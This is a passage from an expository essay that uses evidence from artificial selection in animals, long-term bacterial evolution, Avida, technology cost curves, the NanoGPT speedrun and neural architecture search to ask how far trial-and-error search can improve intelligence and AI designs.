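In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) selected guppies, which are small freshwater fish, for brain size rather than performance. Researchers can weigh a guppy's brain only after killing it, so the team let each pair breed first, then weighed the parents' brains and bred the next generation from the offspring of parents whose brains were unusually large or small for their body length. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* reports that the team started with three separate stocks of 75 pairs and bred from roughly the top and bottom quarter.

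The large-brained and small-brained guppy lines differed in brain size by 9% after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*. If both lines had changed equally, the large-brained fish had gained about 7%. At that pace, which no one has shown guppies could sustain, a brain would triple in size in about 77 generations. Gingerich's data imply a similar figure for hominids, fewer than 90 generations, if every change had gone in the same direction.

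In the first learning test, fish had to use the number of symbols on a card to find food, and large-brained females did better than small-brained ones. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. The larger brains also had drawbacks. The gut was about 20% smaller in large-brained males and 8% smaller in large-brained females, and the large-brained lines produced 19% fewer offspring in their first brood. Kotrschal (2015) adds that large-brained females grew more slowly for their first ten weeks.

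The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that the first test showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended the claim in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. The lines also differ in temperament. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, link larger brains with a more "proactive" personality, and a bolder fish might reach the food sooner without having learned more. Brain size did not predict how the fish learned in a later test of 96 females, which repeatedly switched which choice earned a reward. Selection on brain weight reliably produced heavier brains, but how much it improved the fish's thinking is still in doubt.

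### Rats bred for one maze

*Tolman and Tryon* (Innis, 1992) recounts that the psychologist Edward Tolman published the first study of rats bred for learning mazes. His student Robert Tryon continued the work on a much larger scale. Tryon ran rats through a maze with 17 junctions, then mated the rats that made the fewest errors with one another, and likewise those that made the most. After about seven generations, nearly all the "maze-bright" rats made fewer errors than nearly all the "maze-dull" ones. About ten more generations of selection barely widened the gap. *The Inheritance of Brightness and Dullness in Maze Learning Ability* (Heron, 1941) reports a separate breeding experiment that ran for 16 generations.

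Tryon had bred rats that were better at his maze, but not generally cleverer. In 1949 Lloyd Searle gave both strains a wide range of tests and found that the dull rats equalled or beat the bright ones in several other mazes. The bright rats were more motivated by food, the reward in Tryon's maze, and less motivated to escape from water. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* reports that when Tolman and colleagues tested whether the rats would take a shortcut to a goal, roughly equal numbers of bright and dull rats took it. The paper also points out that a rat could solve Tryon's maze without any sense of the layout, by memorising a series of turns or perhaps by following the scent of earlier rats.

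Tryon (1942) warned against calling a score in one maze "maze ability", as if it measured a general capacity to learn mazes. His test counted errors, and a rat could make fewer errors because it was hungrier, not only because it learned better. Automated searches over software have the same problem. Selecting on a narrow test can sometimes produce a broader gain, as it did in Mery and Kawecki's flies, but a breeder can't know whether it has without testing the animals on tasks that weren't used for selection.

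### Bacteria that keep improving

Tryon's rats and the flies improved quickly and then stalled, but both started from small stocks of existing variation. In the biologist Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, selection has continued for much longer and has had to rely on new mutations. In 1988 he started twelve populations from almost identical cells. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can later thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. *The stagnation paradox* reports that the experiment had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted it.

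Many biologists would once have expected the bacteria to stop improving after a few thousand generations. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that every population was still adapting after 61,500. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. If t is the number of generations and w is fitness relative to the ancestor, the curves are

w = 1 + at/(t + b) and w = (1 + bt)^a,

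with a and b fitted separately for each. Both get flatter over time. The first, a hyperbola, can never rise above 1 + a, while the second, a power law, has no upper limit. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* describes the power law as a much better fit. When Wiser's team used only the first 20,000 generations to predict the rest, the hyperbola predicted too little improvement, while the power law was accurate.

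*What is adaptation by natural selection?* explains that two simple assumptions produce a power law. The first is that lineages with different useful mutations compete, so many improvements are lost. The second is that each new mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fitter. This resembles the slowdown in Fisher's model, except that the bacteria show no sign of nearing an optimum.

A curve without an upper limit can still rise very slowly. With a ≈ 0.095 and b ≈ 0.005, Wiser's power law gives a fitness of 1.7 after 50,000 generations and 2.1 after 500,000, which would take about two centuries. After a million years it would still be below 5. The data are also consistent with a limit far above the fitness reached so far. Fitness in this experiment means success in competition with the ancestor in the same flask. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved bacteria produced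 fewer cells than their ancestor when each grew alone, so these gains were specific to what the experiment selected for.

### Why citrate took 31,500 generations

One population made a sudden advance. The medium contains citrate, a potential food that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, bacteria in one flask began to use it, and their descendants took over the population. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that after 30 years only one of the twelve populations had evolved this ability.

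A lack of trials cannot fully explain the delay. By then each population had been through billions of mutations, while a genome of 4.6 million letters allows only about 14 million single-letter changes, so nearly every such change must have occurred many times. When Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted the population from samples frozen at different times, citrate use evolved again only in bacteria frozen after generation 20,000. Earlier mutations had evidently made citrate use more likely to evolve. The decisive mutation then copied a citrate transporter gene to a place in the genome where it was active in the presence of oxygen. Leon and colleagues conclude that a lineage also had to remain capable of this change until competition from other improvements died down.

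The ability to use citrate evolved much more easily under different conditions. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues left *E. coli* for long periods in cultures where citrate was the main food remaining. They isolated 46 citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. In Lenski's flasks, bacteria compete mainly for glucose and move to fresh medium every day, so a weak ability to use citrate gave them little advantage. How far a search must go before a change is rewarded therefore depends partly on what the evaluator rewards, which an engineer can change.

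### Digital organisms and the value of partial credit

The clearest test of this point used computer programs. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported experiments with Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Programs earned extra processing time for performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and returns a 1 at each position where they match.

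A program can build all nine functions from a single logic instruction, NAND, which returns 0 only when both inputs are 1. EQU needs at least five NANDs, plus other instructions that move the data into place. The shortest version the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Harder functions earned larger rewards, from doubling a program's speed for the easiest to multiplying it by 32 for EQU. The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward.

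| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed despite testing more programs, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. They tested more because their programs tended to have shorter genomes and so copied themselves faster. The extra trials did not make up for the lack of partial credit, just as hill climbing was hopeless in the bit-string searches when only the perfect string scored.

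The simpler functions supplied parts for EQU. In one population that the team traced step by step, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Simpler functions also used 22 of those 35 instructions. No particular simpler function was essential, because EQU evolved in at least one population no matter which one or two of them went unrewarded.

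Not every step had to be an improvement. Just before EQU appeared in that population, a mutation destroyed the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried the resulting genotype. The next mutation in their line produced EQU, and when the researchers undid the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. EQU depended on a harmful mutation in this way in three of the 23 populations. A varied population can therefore sometimes get past one or a few harmful mutations that would stop a search that keeps a single candidate and accepts only improvements, if the useful mutation arrives before the programs carrying the harmful ones die out.

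The researchers already knew which simpler functions could serve as parts of EQU, so they could reward those functions. No one has such a list for general intelligence, but rivals may supply some of the missing steps. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* added parasites to Avida that infect a program by performing the same logic functions. Selection then favors programs that evolve functions their parasites lack, and parasites that evolve to match them, so the test gets harder without anyone redesigning it.

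### How far these experiments went

None of these experiments has produced a qualitative leap in general intelligence. The flies learned faster but were otherwise ordinary flies, and nothing suggests that the guppies or rats gained a new kind of reasoning. The bacteria have no brains, and the Avida programs performed fixed logic functions.

The animal experiments were too short to be strong evidence against such a leap. Mery's flies had been through 57 generations at the time of his thesis, with selection suspended in several of them. Fifty-seven human generations would take about 1,400 years. The hominid brain growth that Gingerich studied took 127,600 generations. The *E. coli* experiment has run for more than half that many, but bacteria could not show a gain in intelligence. Flies take two weeks per generation, so selecting them for learning over even 1,000 generations would take 38 years.

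## How far human tinkering has improved technology and AI

Breeders choose which animals reproduce, but they have to wait for useful mutations to appear. Engineers can also choose which changes to try, based on a theory, past failures or a hunch. The inference from evolution depends partly on how engineers made most of their progress. If they mainly tried things, a computer that tries far more things might go much further, but its speed alone would help much less if they had to understand each step first.

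### Faster wheels without better theories

In 2019 Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and his colleagues tested whether people can improve a device without learning how it works. French university students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible arrangements. Each student had five trials and then passed their last two arrangements and the scores to the next student in a chain of five.

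Across 14 chains, the average speed on a student's last trial rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would reach about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap in four handovers. The students' understanding of what makes a wheel fast did not improve. Speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and on where the wheel's centre of mass starts. When students had to predict which of two wheels would win, they scored an average of 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

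Students in another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved no faster, perhaps because most of the theories were poor. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, and tried a narrower range of wheels.

Derex and colleagues consider the wheel a conservative test because a device with only two relevant variables should be easy to understand, but it is also easy to search. Even 25 wheels picked at random would include, on average, one from the fastest 4%. The students did better than random picking because they favoured wheels whose centre of mass was in a useful place, so they had some helpful intuition, which the chains did not improve. They also got quick, exact feedback, and the researchers had already designed the spokes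 and weights. The experiment shows that selection can work without a good theory in a small design space, but a good theory might help far more on a device with forty weights.

### How interdependent parts slow improvement

Real products have many parts, and changing one often means changing others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (James McNerney and colleagues, 2009) models how this affects trial and error. In each attempt, a designer picks a part at random and tries new versions of it and of every part that depends on it. The new versions have random costs, and the designer keeps them only if they cost less in total than the old ones.

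After n attempts, the cost y follows

y(n) ∝ n^(−1/(γd*)),

as *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) summarises the result. The design complexity, d*, is 1 if every part can change alone, and it rises with the number of parts that have to change together. The number γ describes how rare cheap versions are: the chance that a part costs less than some small amount c is proportional to c^γ.

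The formula follows from the chance of getting several lucky draws at once. For d parts to cost less than s in total, each must be cheap, and the chance of a total below s is proportional to s^(γd). The best of n attempts is about a one-in-n result, so s shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(γd)). With γ equal to 1, this gives the following figures.

| Design complexity, d* | Cost after ten times as many attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
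|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of the earlier cost | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 46% | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 79% | About 1,000 times as many |

Suppose the bulb, battery and casing of a lamp all have to change together, so d* is 3. If the lamp costs £20 after 1,000 attempts, it will cost £10 after 8,000 and £5 after 64,000. If each part could change alone, the cost would reach £5 after 4,000 attempts in total. By letting parts change separately, standard fittings make later tinkering much more productive, just as lowering K does in Kauffman's NK model.

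Industry data follow a power law, as the model predicts. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total production doubled, and the price of solar panels later fell at a similar rate. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) uses the name "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that costs follow such a power law. A 20% fall per doubling means that 1/(γd*) is about 0.32, so γd* is about 3.1. A technology whose cost falls by only 5% per doubling would have a γd* of about 14.

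This agreement is only weak support for the model, because anyone can choose γ and d* to match a known curve. A real test would be to map which parts of a product depend on which, and use that to predict how quickly its cost should fall. Production is also a stand-in for attempts at improvement. If production grows by a constant percentage each year, a cost that falls by a constant percentage each year will also follow a power law when plotted against production. When Béla Nagy and colleagues compared 62 technologies in 2013, Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than a steady decline over time did.

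Some costs stop falling. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity* reports that the cost of building coal-fired power stations in the United States fell from 1902 to 1970 and then rose until 1990, while the price of coal fluctuated with no long-term trend. Improving the plants could not make the electricity cheaper than the coal burned to produce it. People also differ in how much they gain from repeated attempts. *Quantifying dynamics of failure* notes that search models explain power-law improvement but not why people who fail repeatedly split into two groups whose results diverge.

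The model leaves out science as well. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) traces the approach back to a 1986 model by the economist John Muth, in which factory workers search at random for better techniques. It objects that none of the models in this tradition includes the exchange between science and technology. A scientific discovery can show that a part is unnecessary, or add cheap versions that were not among the original options. The paper also describes simulations by Arthur and Polak in which logic circuits evolved towards several goals, and complex circuits appeared only after circuits of intermediate complexity. The Avida programs needed such intermediate steps too.

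### More researchers for the same progress

If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, steady progress should require more and more effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures this for computer chips, treating growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. The number of components on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (The Register, 2017), which covers an earlier version of the study, reports that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, halving every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other industries, products and firms.

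The decline looks much milder when measured per doubling of chip density. If the 18-fold increase took about 43 years, density doubled 21 or 22 times, and each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. Each halving of the lamp's cost took eight times as many attempts as the one before. Researchers and attempts are different units, and computer simulation now lets each researcher test more designs. But for the number of tests to have grown eightfold with each doubling, tests per researcher would have had to grow about sevenfold every two years. This suggests that knowledge and better tools kept changing what chip designers could try, and that they were not drawing blindly from a fixed stock of possibilities.

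Economists also disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts the result under the "level-log specification" of Bloom and colleagues, which implies that a constant number of researchers should produce a constant *percentage* gain each year, but asks why that should be the benchmark. Progress per researcher has risen if it is measured by the number of components added to a chip. Chip density grew by a factor of about three million in those 43 years, so each researcher now adds roughly 160,000 times as many components in two years as in the early 1970s.

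Both measures are valid, but they suit different questions. The percentage measure is the right one for judging whether exponential growth can continue without more effort, and by that measure it can't. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a falling percentage gain per researcher would not necessarily mean that gains in ability were shrinking.

The study also can't separate trial and error from understanding, since a researcher might spend a day on either. And not every researcher at a chip company works on making components smaller, so the count may overstate the effort that went into shrinking them.

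### How much less computation AI needs each year

AI researchers can measure progress more directly, by algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method matches an older one's performance with a third of the computation, its efficiency gain is 3.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or nearly tripled each year. They put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000 times. In December 2025 Epoch AI's central estimate was that efficiency multiplied by about 6 each year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50 (matching the previous year's best model with 2% of the computation).

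The range is so wide because developers rarely repeat an old training run with a new method. So researchers have to compare models that differ in size, data and method, then estimate how much each difference contributed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that relaxing some of the assumptions can change an estimate by almost a factor of ten. It adds that better data may explain most of the gain, which would make "algorithmic progress" partly a misnomer.

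Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models from scratch. They combined seven published training recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year. The product of the two separate factors is 44, so the savings overlap considerably.

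The gain from data came partly from simple tinkering, in which developers filter a collection in different ways, train a model on each version and keep the filter that works best. But the comparison may understate the value of better recipes. Patel and Han think their main benefit was to make much larger training runs possible, which small models can't show. A blog post, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), had already argued for the importance of data, while noting that new architectures and optimisers were beginning to matter more again.

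### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the components of a modern language model with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most individual changes made a difference of less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in computation, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction compared with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and carries forward a running memory.

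This left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that switching from LSTMs to transformers, which compare all the words in a passage with one another directly, helped more as training runs grew. Transformers needed about an eighth as much computation as LSTMs did to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. A change in how developers divided computation between model size and data also helped more at large scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most additional computation on larger models. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found, with a model named Chinchilla, that size and data should grow equally.

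The next table shows how much the estimated total depends on the size of the training run. The middle row comes from a later essay by Gundlach, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*.

| Operations in the training run | Total efficiency gain, 2012–2023 | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | About 20 times | 1.3 times |
| 10^18 | About 155 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | About 3,360 times | 2.1 times |

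In the largest case, the switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the change in allocation for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total. If this is right, human researchers made most of their measured progress through two changes and comparatively little through a long series of small adjustments.

The result depends on a long extrapolation from transformers with at most 29 million weights, and small errors in the measured trends grow large by 10^22 operations. Very few researchers have tried to train large LSTMs well, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate still falls short of Ho's total by a factor of 6.5, and they did not study the training methods behind recent reasoning models. They also acknowledge a selection effect, because they tested changes already known to have been important.

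The choice of baseline matters as much as the extrapolation. If developers invented nothing but kept multiplying the computation they use by 4.1 each year, the historical rate, their models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by 63% a year, because a transformer's lead widens with scale. Their advantage over last year's transformer wouldn't grow. Some of the gains that look like a steady stream of discoveries therefore come from the transformer, invented in 2017, becoming more valuable as computation increases.

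Trial and error is harder in AI because some ideas improve large models but have no effect on small ones, or even make small ones worse. A researcher who tests ideas only on small models will miss these. Judging them accurately requires expensive trials on large models, so researchers can run fewer trials.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most of this tinkering happens inside companies, but one public competition, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), has kept a detailed record. Contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed body of web text, which means it predicts each next piece of text about as well as someone choosing evenly among 27 possibilities. Contributors can change almost anything except the text, and they have to repeat the training enough times to show that the result isn't luck.

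The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By March 2026 the list had reached 77 records and the time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Four of the 77 entries credit an AI agent alongside a person. An automated system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, according to a social media post from June (Wang, 2026).

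The first 20 improvements in the log, up to January 2025, made training 15.3 times faster. The five largest account for about 60% of that speedup on a logarithmic scale, and the other 15 for about 40%.

| Change | Minutes before and after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| A new activation function and other updates to the architecture | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47 times |
| A better learning rate and a new way to encode word order | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43 times |
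| A library that computes attention over longer text efficiently | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43 times |
| Connections that skip layers, with two smaller changes | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32 times |
| A new optimiser, Muon | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26 times |
| The other 15 improvements together | – | 3.1 times |

Even the largest of these gains made training less than 1.5 times faster, and some combined several changes. Between February 2025 and March 2026, 56 further records together made training 2.1 times faster. Their average gain was 1.3%, compared with about 15% for the first 20 records. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from this later period, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds. Records kept coming because each entry built on the last one, whereas they would have become rare in a series of unrelated attempts.

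The slowdown partly reflects a change in where the ideas came from. Early contributors mostly applied methods that other researchers had already published. METR classified every record with the help of an AI model and estimates that imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. METR also rates most of the progress as fairly shallow. It estimates that changes such as a new library or a tuned setting made training about 21 times faster, and that deeper ideas multiplied this by about 1.5, for a total speedup of 31 times.

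Muon, the invention among the early records, depended on both theory and tinkering. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training, and Muon reshapes each adjustment so that it is about equally strong in every direction. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had worked out the theory of such adjustments and suggested a fast way to approximate them. Jordan and his collaborators then found by experiment that a crude approximation worked well. Its strengths ranged from 0.68 to 1.13 instead of all being 1, and only trials could show that this inaccuracy hardly mattered.

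Some of the gains also carried over to larger models, and the developers of two much larger systems, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later used Muon. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion weights, about twelve times the original size. Training it to match the largest GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a sentence-completion test cost $233, compared with $576 for the earlier method. This cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, a smaller gain than on the small model, which by then trained about 3.5 times faster than at the start. Jordan expects some of the tricks not to scale, and Gundlach found no change in the speedrun that clearly becomes more valuable with model size, as the transformer did.

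It is hard to tell from the log how many trials progress required, because contributors publish only the attempts that worked. A 1% improvement might have followed three failures or three hundred. The speedrun also holds final performance constant, so after 77 records the model predicts text no better than the first one did.

### Computation against insight

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued from the history of the field that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Chess programmers spent decades encoding what good players know, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Sutton also found that in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, hand-built knowledge helped at first, but progress then stalled,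 and search and learning overtook it once computers were fast enough.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that year in *A Better Lesson* that people had only shifted their ingenuity to other parts of the work. Image-recognition networks work well largely because their designers built in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. People also design the architectures and collect the training data.

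Measurements from language models partly support each view. Transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with computation, as Sutton would expect, and clever small adjustments added little by comparison. Yet the transformer was a human design, and researchers had been training LSTM language models for years before anyone proposed it. More computation would have improved those LSTMs without turning them into transformers. Sutton also cites only successes and doesn't count the general methods that people tried and abandoned.

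The most relevant point in Brooks's reply is that learning and search still took place within designs that people had made. Sutton himself wanted researchers to build systems that can make discoveries, rather than build in what people have already discovered. A program that started from simple parts and found an architecture as useful as the transformer would answer much of Brooks's objection.

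## Automated search over AI designs without language models

Researchers have used evolutionary programs to design neural networks since the late 1980s. None of these programs has built a design from simple parts that is as useful as the transformer. Some found designs that beat human ones on particular tests, but their success depended heavily on what people had built into the search.

### The outer loop and its cost

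In all these searches, a program repeatedly proposes a design, trains a network built to it, scores the network on data it wasn't trained on, and uses the score to decide what to propose next. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) estimated how long one candidate occupies a single GPU, the type of chip that trains most networks.

| How the search scores a candidate | Small language model | Small image classifier |
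|---|---|---|
| Trains it fully | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| Trains it briefly and continues only if it does well | 9 minutes on average | 19 minutes on average |
| Lets it borrow weights from one large shared network | 12 seconds | 48 seconds |

The faster methods give less accurate scores. The earliest large searches trained every candidate separately, so they needed a great deal of hardware.

### A network that designs networks

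Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network, the controller, to design others. The controller writes a design as a list of choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer. A program builds and trains that network, then turns its accuracy into a reward, R. If b is the average of recent rewards and P is the probability that the controller gave to the design, the program changes the controller's weights in proportion to

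(R − b) × the gradient of log P.

Choices that led to better-than-average networks therefore become more likely.

The search trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that it ran for two weeks, but an earlier survey, *AutoML* (2019), reports 28 days. After the search had tried 12,800 designs for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the best network had an error rate of 3.65%. A comparable human design had 3.74%, and another human design had 3.46%.

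People contributed a good deal to that result. When the controller also had to choose how far each filter moves between readings, the error rate of its best network rose from 5.50% to 6.01%, because the larger space was harder to search. Zoph and Le reached 3.65% by fixing the positions of two layers, having the controller design layers in groups of three, and enlarging the winning network by hand.

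They also searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that a network such as an LSTM applies to each word in turn. The controller tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10^16 possible cells and beat a random search. Its best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard text collection, compared with 66.0 for the previous record. (A perplexity of 62.4 means that the model predicts each word about as well as someone choosing evenly among 62.4 words.) By 2019, LSTMs designed by people had reached 57.3 and 54.4, according to Li and Talwalkar. Better training methods explain part of that improvement, so the lower scores don't prove that the machine-designed cell was worse.

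### Evolved image classifiers

*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) used a simpler search. It started with 1,000 very poor single-layer networks. A computer repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the worse one, and added a mutated copy of the better one. The copy kept its parent's trained weights wherever they still fitted, so, unlike in animals, learning carried over between generations.

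The best of five runs classified 94.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 96.7% for the best human design. Without selection, the same hardware reached only 87.3% in the same time. Selection clearly mattered, although the unselected networks stayed small and used far less computation. Real and colleagues chose mutations that resembled changes a human designer might make, so the mutations were not entirely blind.

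Some populations got stuck at inferior local optima. Larger populations did better, and a burst of extra mutations could free a stuck population. Combining two parents did not help, although it does in MacKay's model of sexual evolution. Layers may depend on one another too much for parts of two networks to work well together.

The five runs together took about 4 × 10^20 operations, less than a millionth of the estimated total for training Grok 4. A company could now repeat the experiment cheaply, but not if the candidates were as large as its best models.

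*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) describes a search that finally beat human designs. The search deleted the oldest network in the population instead of the worst, which kept it from settling too early on one kind of design. In about a week, 450 GPUs tested 20,000 candidates. An enlarged version of the winner set a record of 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a much harder collection of pictures. Evolution reached similar accuracy to Zoph and Le's type of controller, and both did better than random search.

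In 2020, other Google researchers applied the human-designed transformer to images and reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. They used much more training data, so this wasn't a fair comparison between designs either.

### When random search almost keeps up

The 2018 search looked for only two small modules, which a fixed outer structure repeated many times. Each module combines earlier results in five steps, and at each step the search picks two inputs and two of eight ready-made operations. This allows about 3 × 10^29 pairs of modules, nearly as many as there are 100-bit strings, though many of the pairs are equivalent. The search still found a record-breaking design within 20,000 trials.

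Li and Talwalkar tested whether such results required a clever search method. Their simplest method picked designs at random, trained each one briefly, and kept training only the best quarter at each stage. They compared it with two leading methods, ENAS and DARTS, on search spaces that other researchers had built.

| Search method | Perplexity on text | Lowest error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.62% |
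| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.71% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2.85% |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |

Random search with early stopping roughly matched ENAS and came close to DARTS. Earlier papers had made random search look worse by giving it very few tries, in one case a single design. These figures are uncertain. A second run of random search with shared weights gave a perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5, and another group got 58.6 when it retrained the ENAS design. Li and Talwalkar found that none of 12 recent papers on new search methods supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

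Random search did so well because people had already filled the spaces with good designs. The text space held about 2.6 billion cells, and random search tried just over 300. Three hundred random picks have a 95% chance of including one of the best 1%, so cells as good as those from the leading methods could not have been very rare. In an earlier test on pictures, the best of 24 random designs had an average error of 3.29%, lower than the 3.65% that Zoph and Le found after 12,800 trials, although training methods had improved in the meantime.

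People had spent decades finding convolutions, activation functions and ways to train deep networks, and the searches rearranged those parts. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how common good minds are among all possible designs.

### Starting from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of this help. Each program had one function to set up the memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. The search could fill these functions by choosing from 65 operations of the kind taught at school, such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. It had no ready-made neural networks or derivatives, so it had to find any method of learning by itself.

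In the main experiments, programs could have up to 87 instructions. There are more than 10^130 possible programs of that length, even without counting the choice of which numbers each operation acts on. Good programs were also rare. Even when Real and colleagues fixed the program lengths and supplied only the necessary operations, only about one random program in 10 million beat their reference method at fitting a straight-line relationship. On another easy task, the figure was about one in 10^12.

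Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the first of these tasks, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. When the relationship was no longer a straight line, random search found nothing. Evolution found a two-layer neural network and, when it had to solve many such tasks with one program, also found backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a network's weights. But the researchers had generated the data with a two-layer network and allowed only the operations needed to build and train one, so they knew that the small set of operations available to the search was sufficient.

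The main experiments were less restricted, starting from empty programs and allowing nearly all the operations. Their tasks included telling two classes of tiny pictures apart. Up to 10,000 processes ran for five days. If each tested 10,000 programs a second, the highest speed reported, that would be about 4 × 10^13 trials, roughly two billion times as many as in the 2018 image search. So many trials are possible only because each program was tiny and trained on very little data.

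In 13 of 20 experiments, the search produced a program that beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new tasks. The best program got 84.1% of full-size pictures right, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network. The search had found several techniques that researchers already used, including adding noise to the inputs, keeping every adjustment the same size, and combining the weights from all stages of training. Small discoveries made later ones reachable, much as simpler functions did in Avida.

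The search also adapted its programs to the task. When there was time for only a few passes through the data, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that falls during training, even though no one had specified that this would help. When there was more time, three of 30 runs did so.

The experiment is the best evidence among these searches that blind variation can find a method of learning, given about 10^13 trials and a score that rewards partial success. The techniques it found were already familiar, and its programs had no way to express convolutions, which good image classifiers relied on. Some programs set their learning rate equal to the length of a vector, which happened to be a good value on the small tasks but a bad one on larger pictures. The researchers found such coincidences by reading the code and corrected them by hand.

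### What a gradient adds to a score

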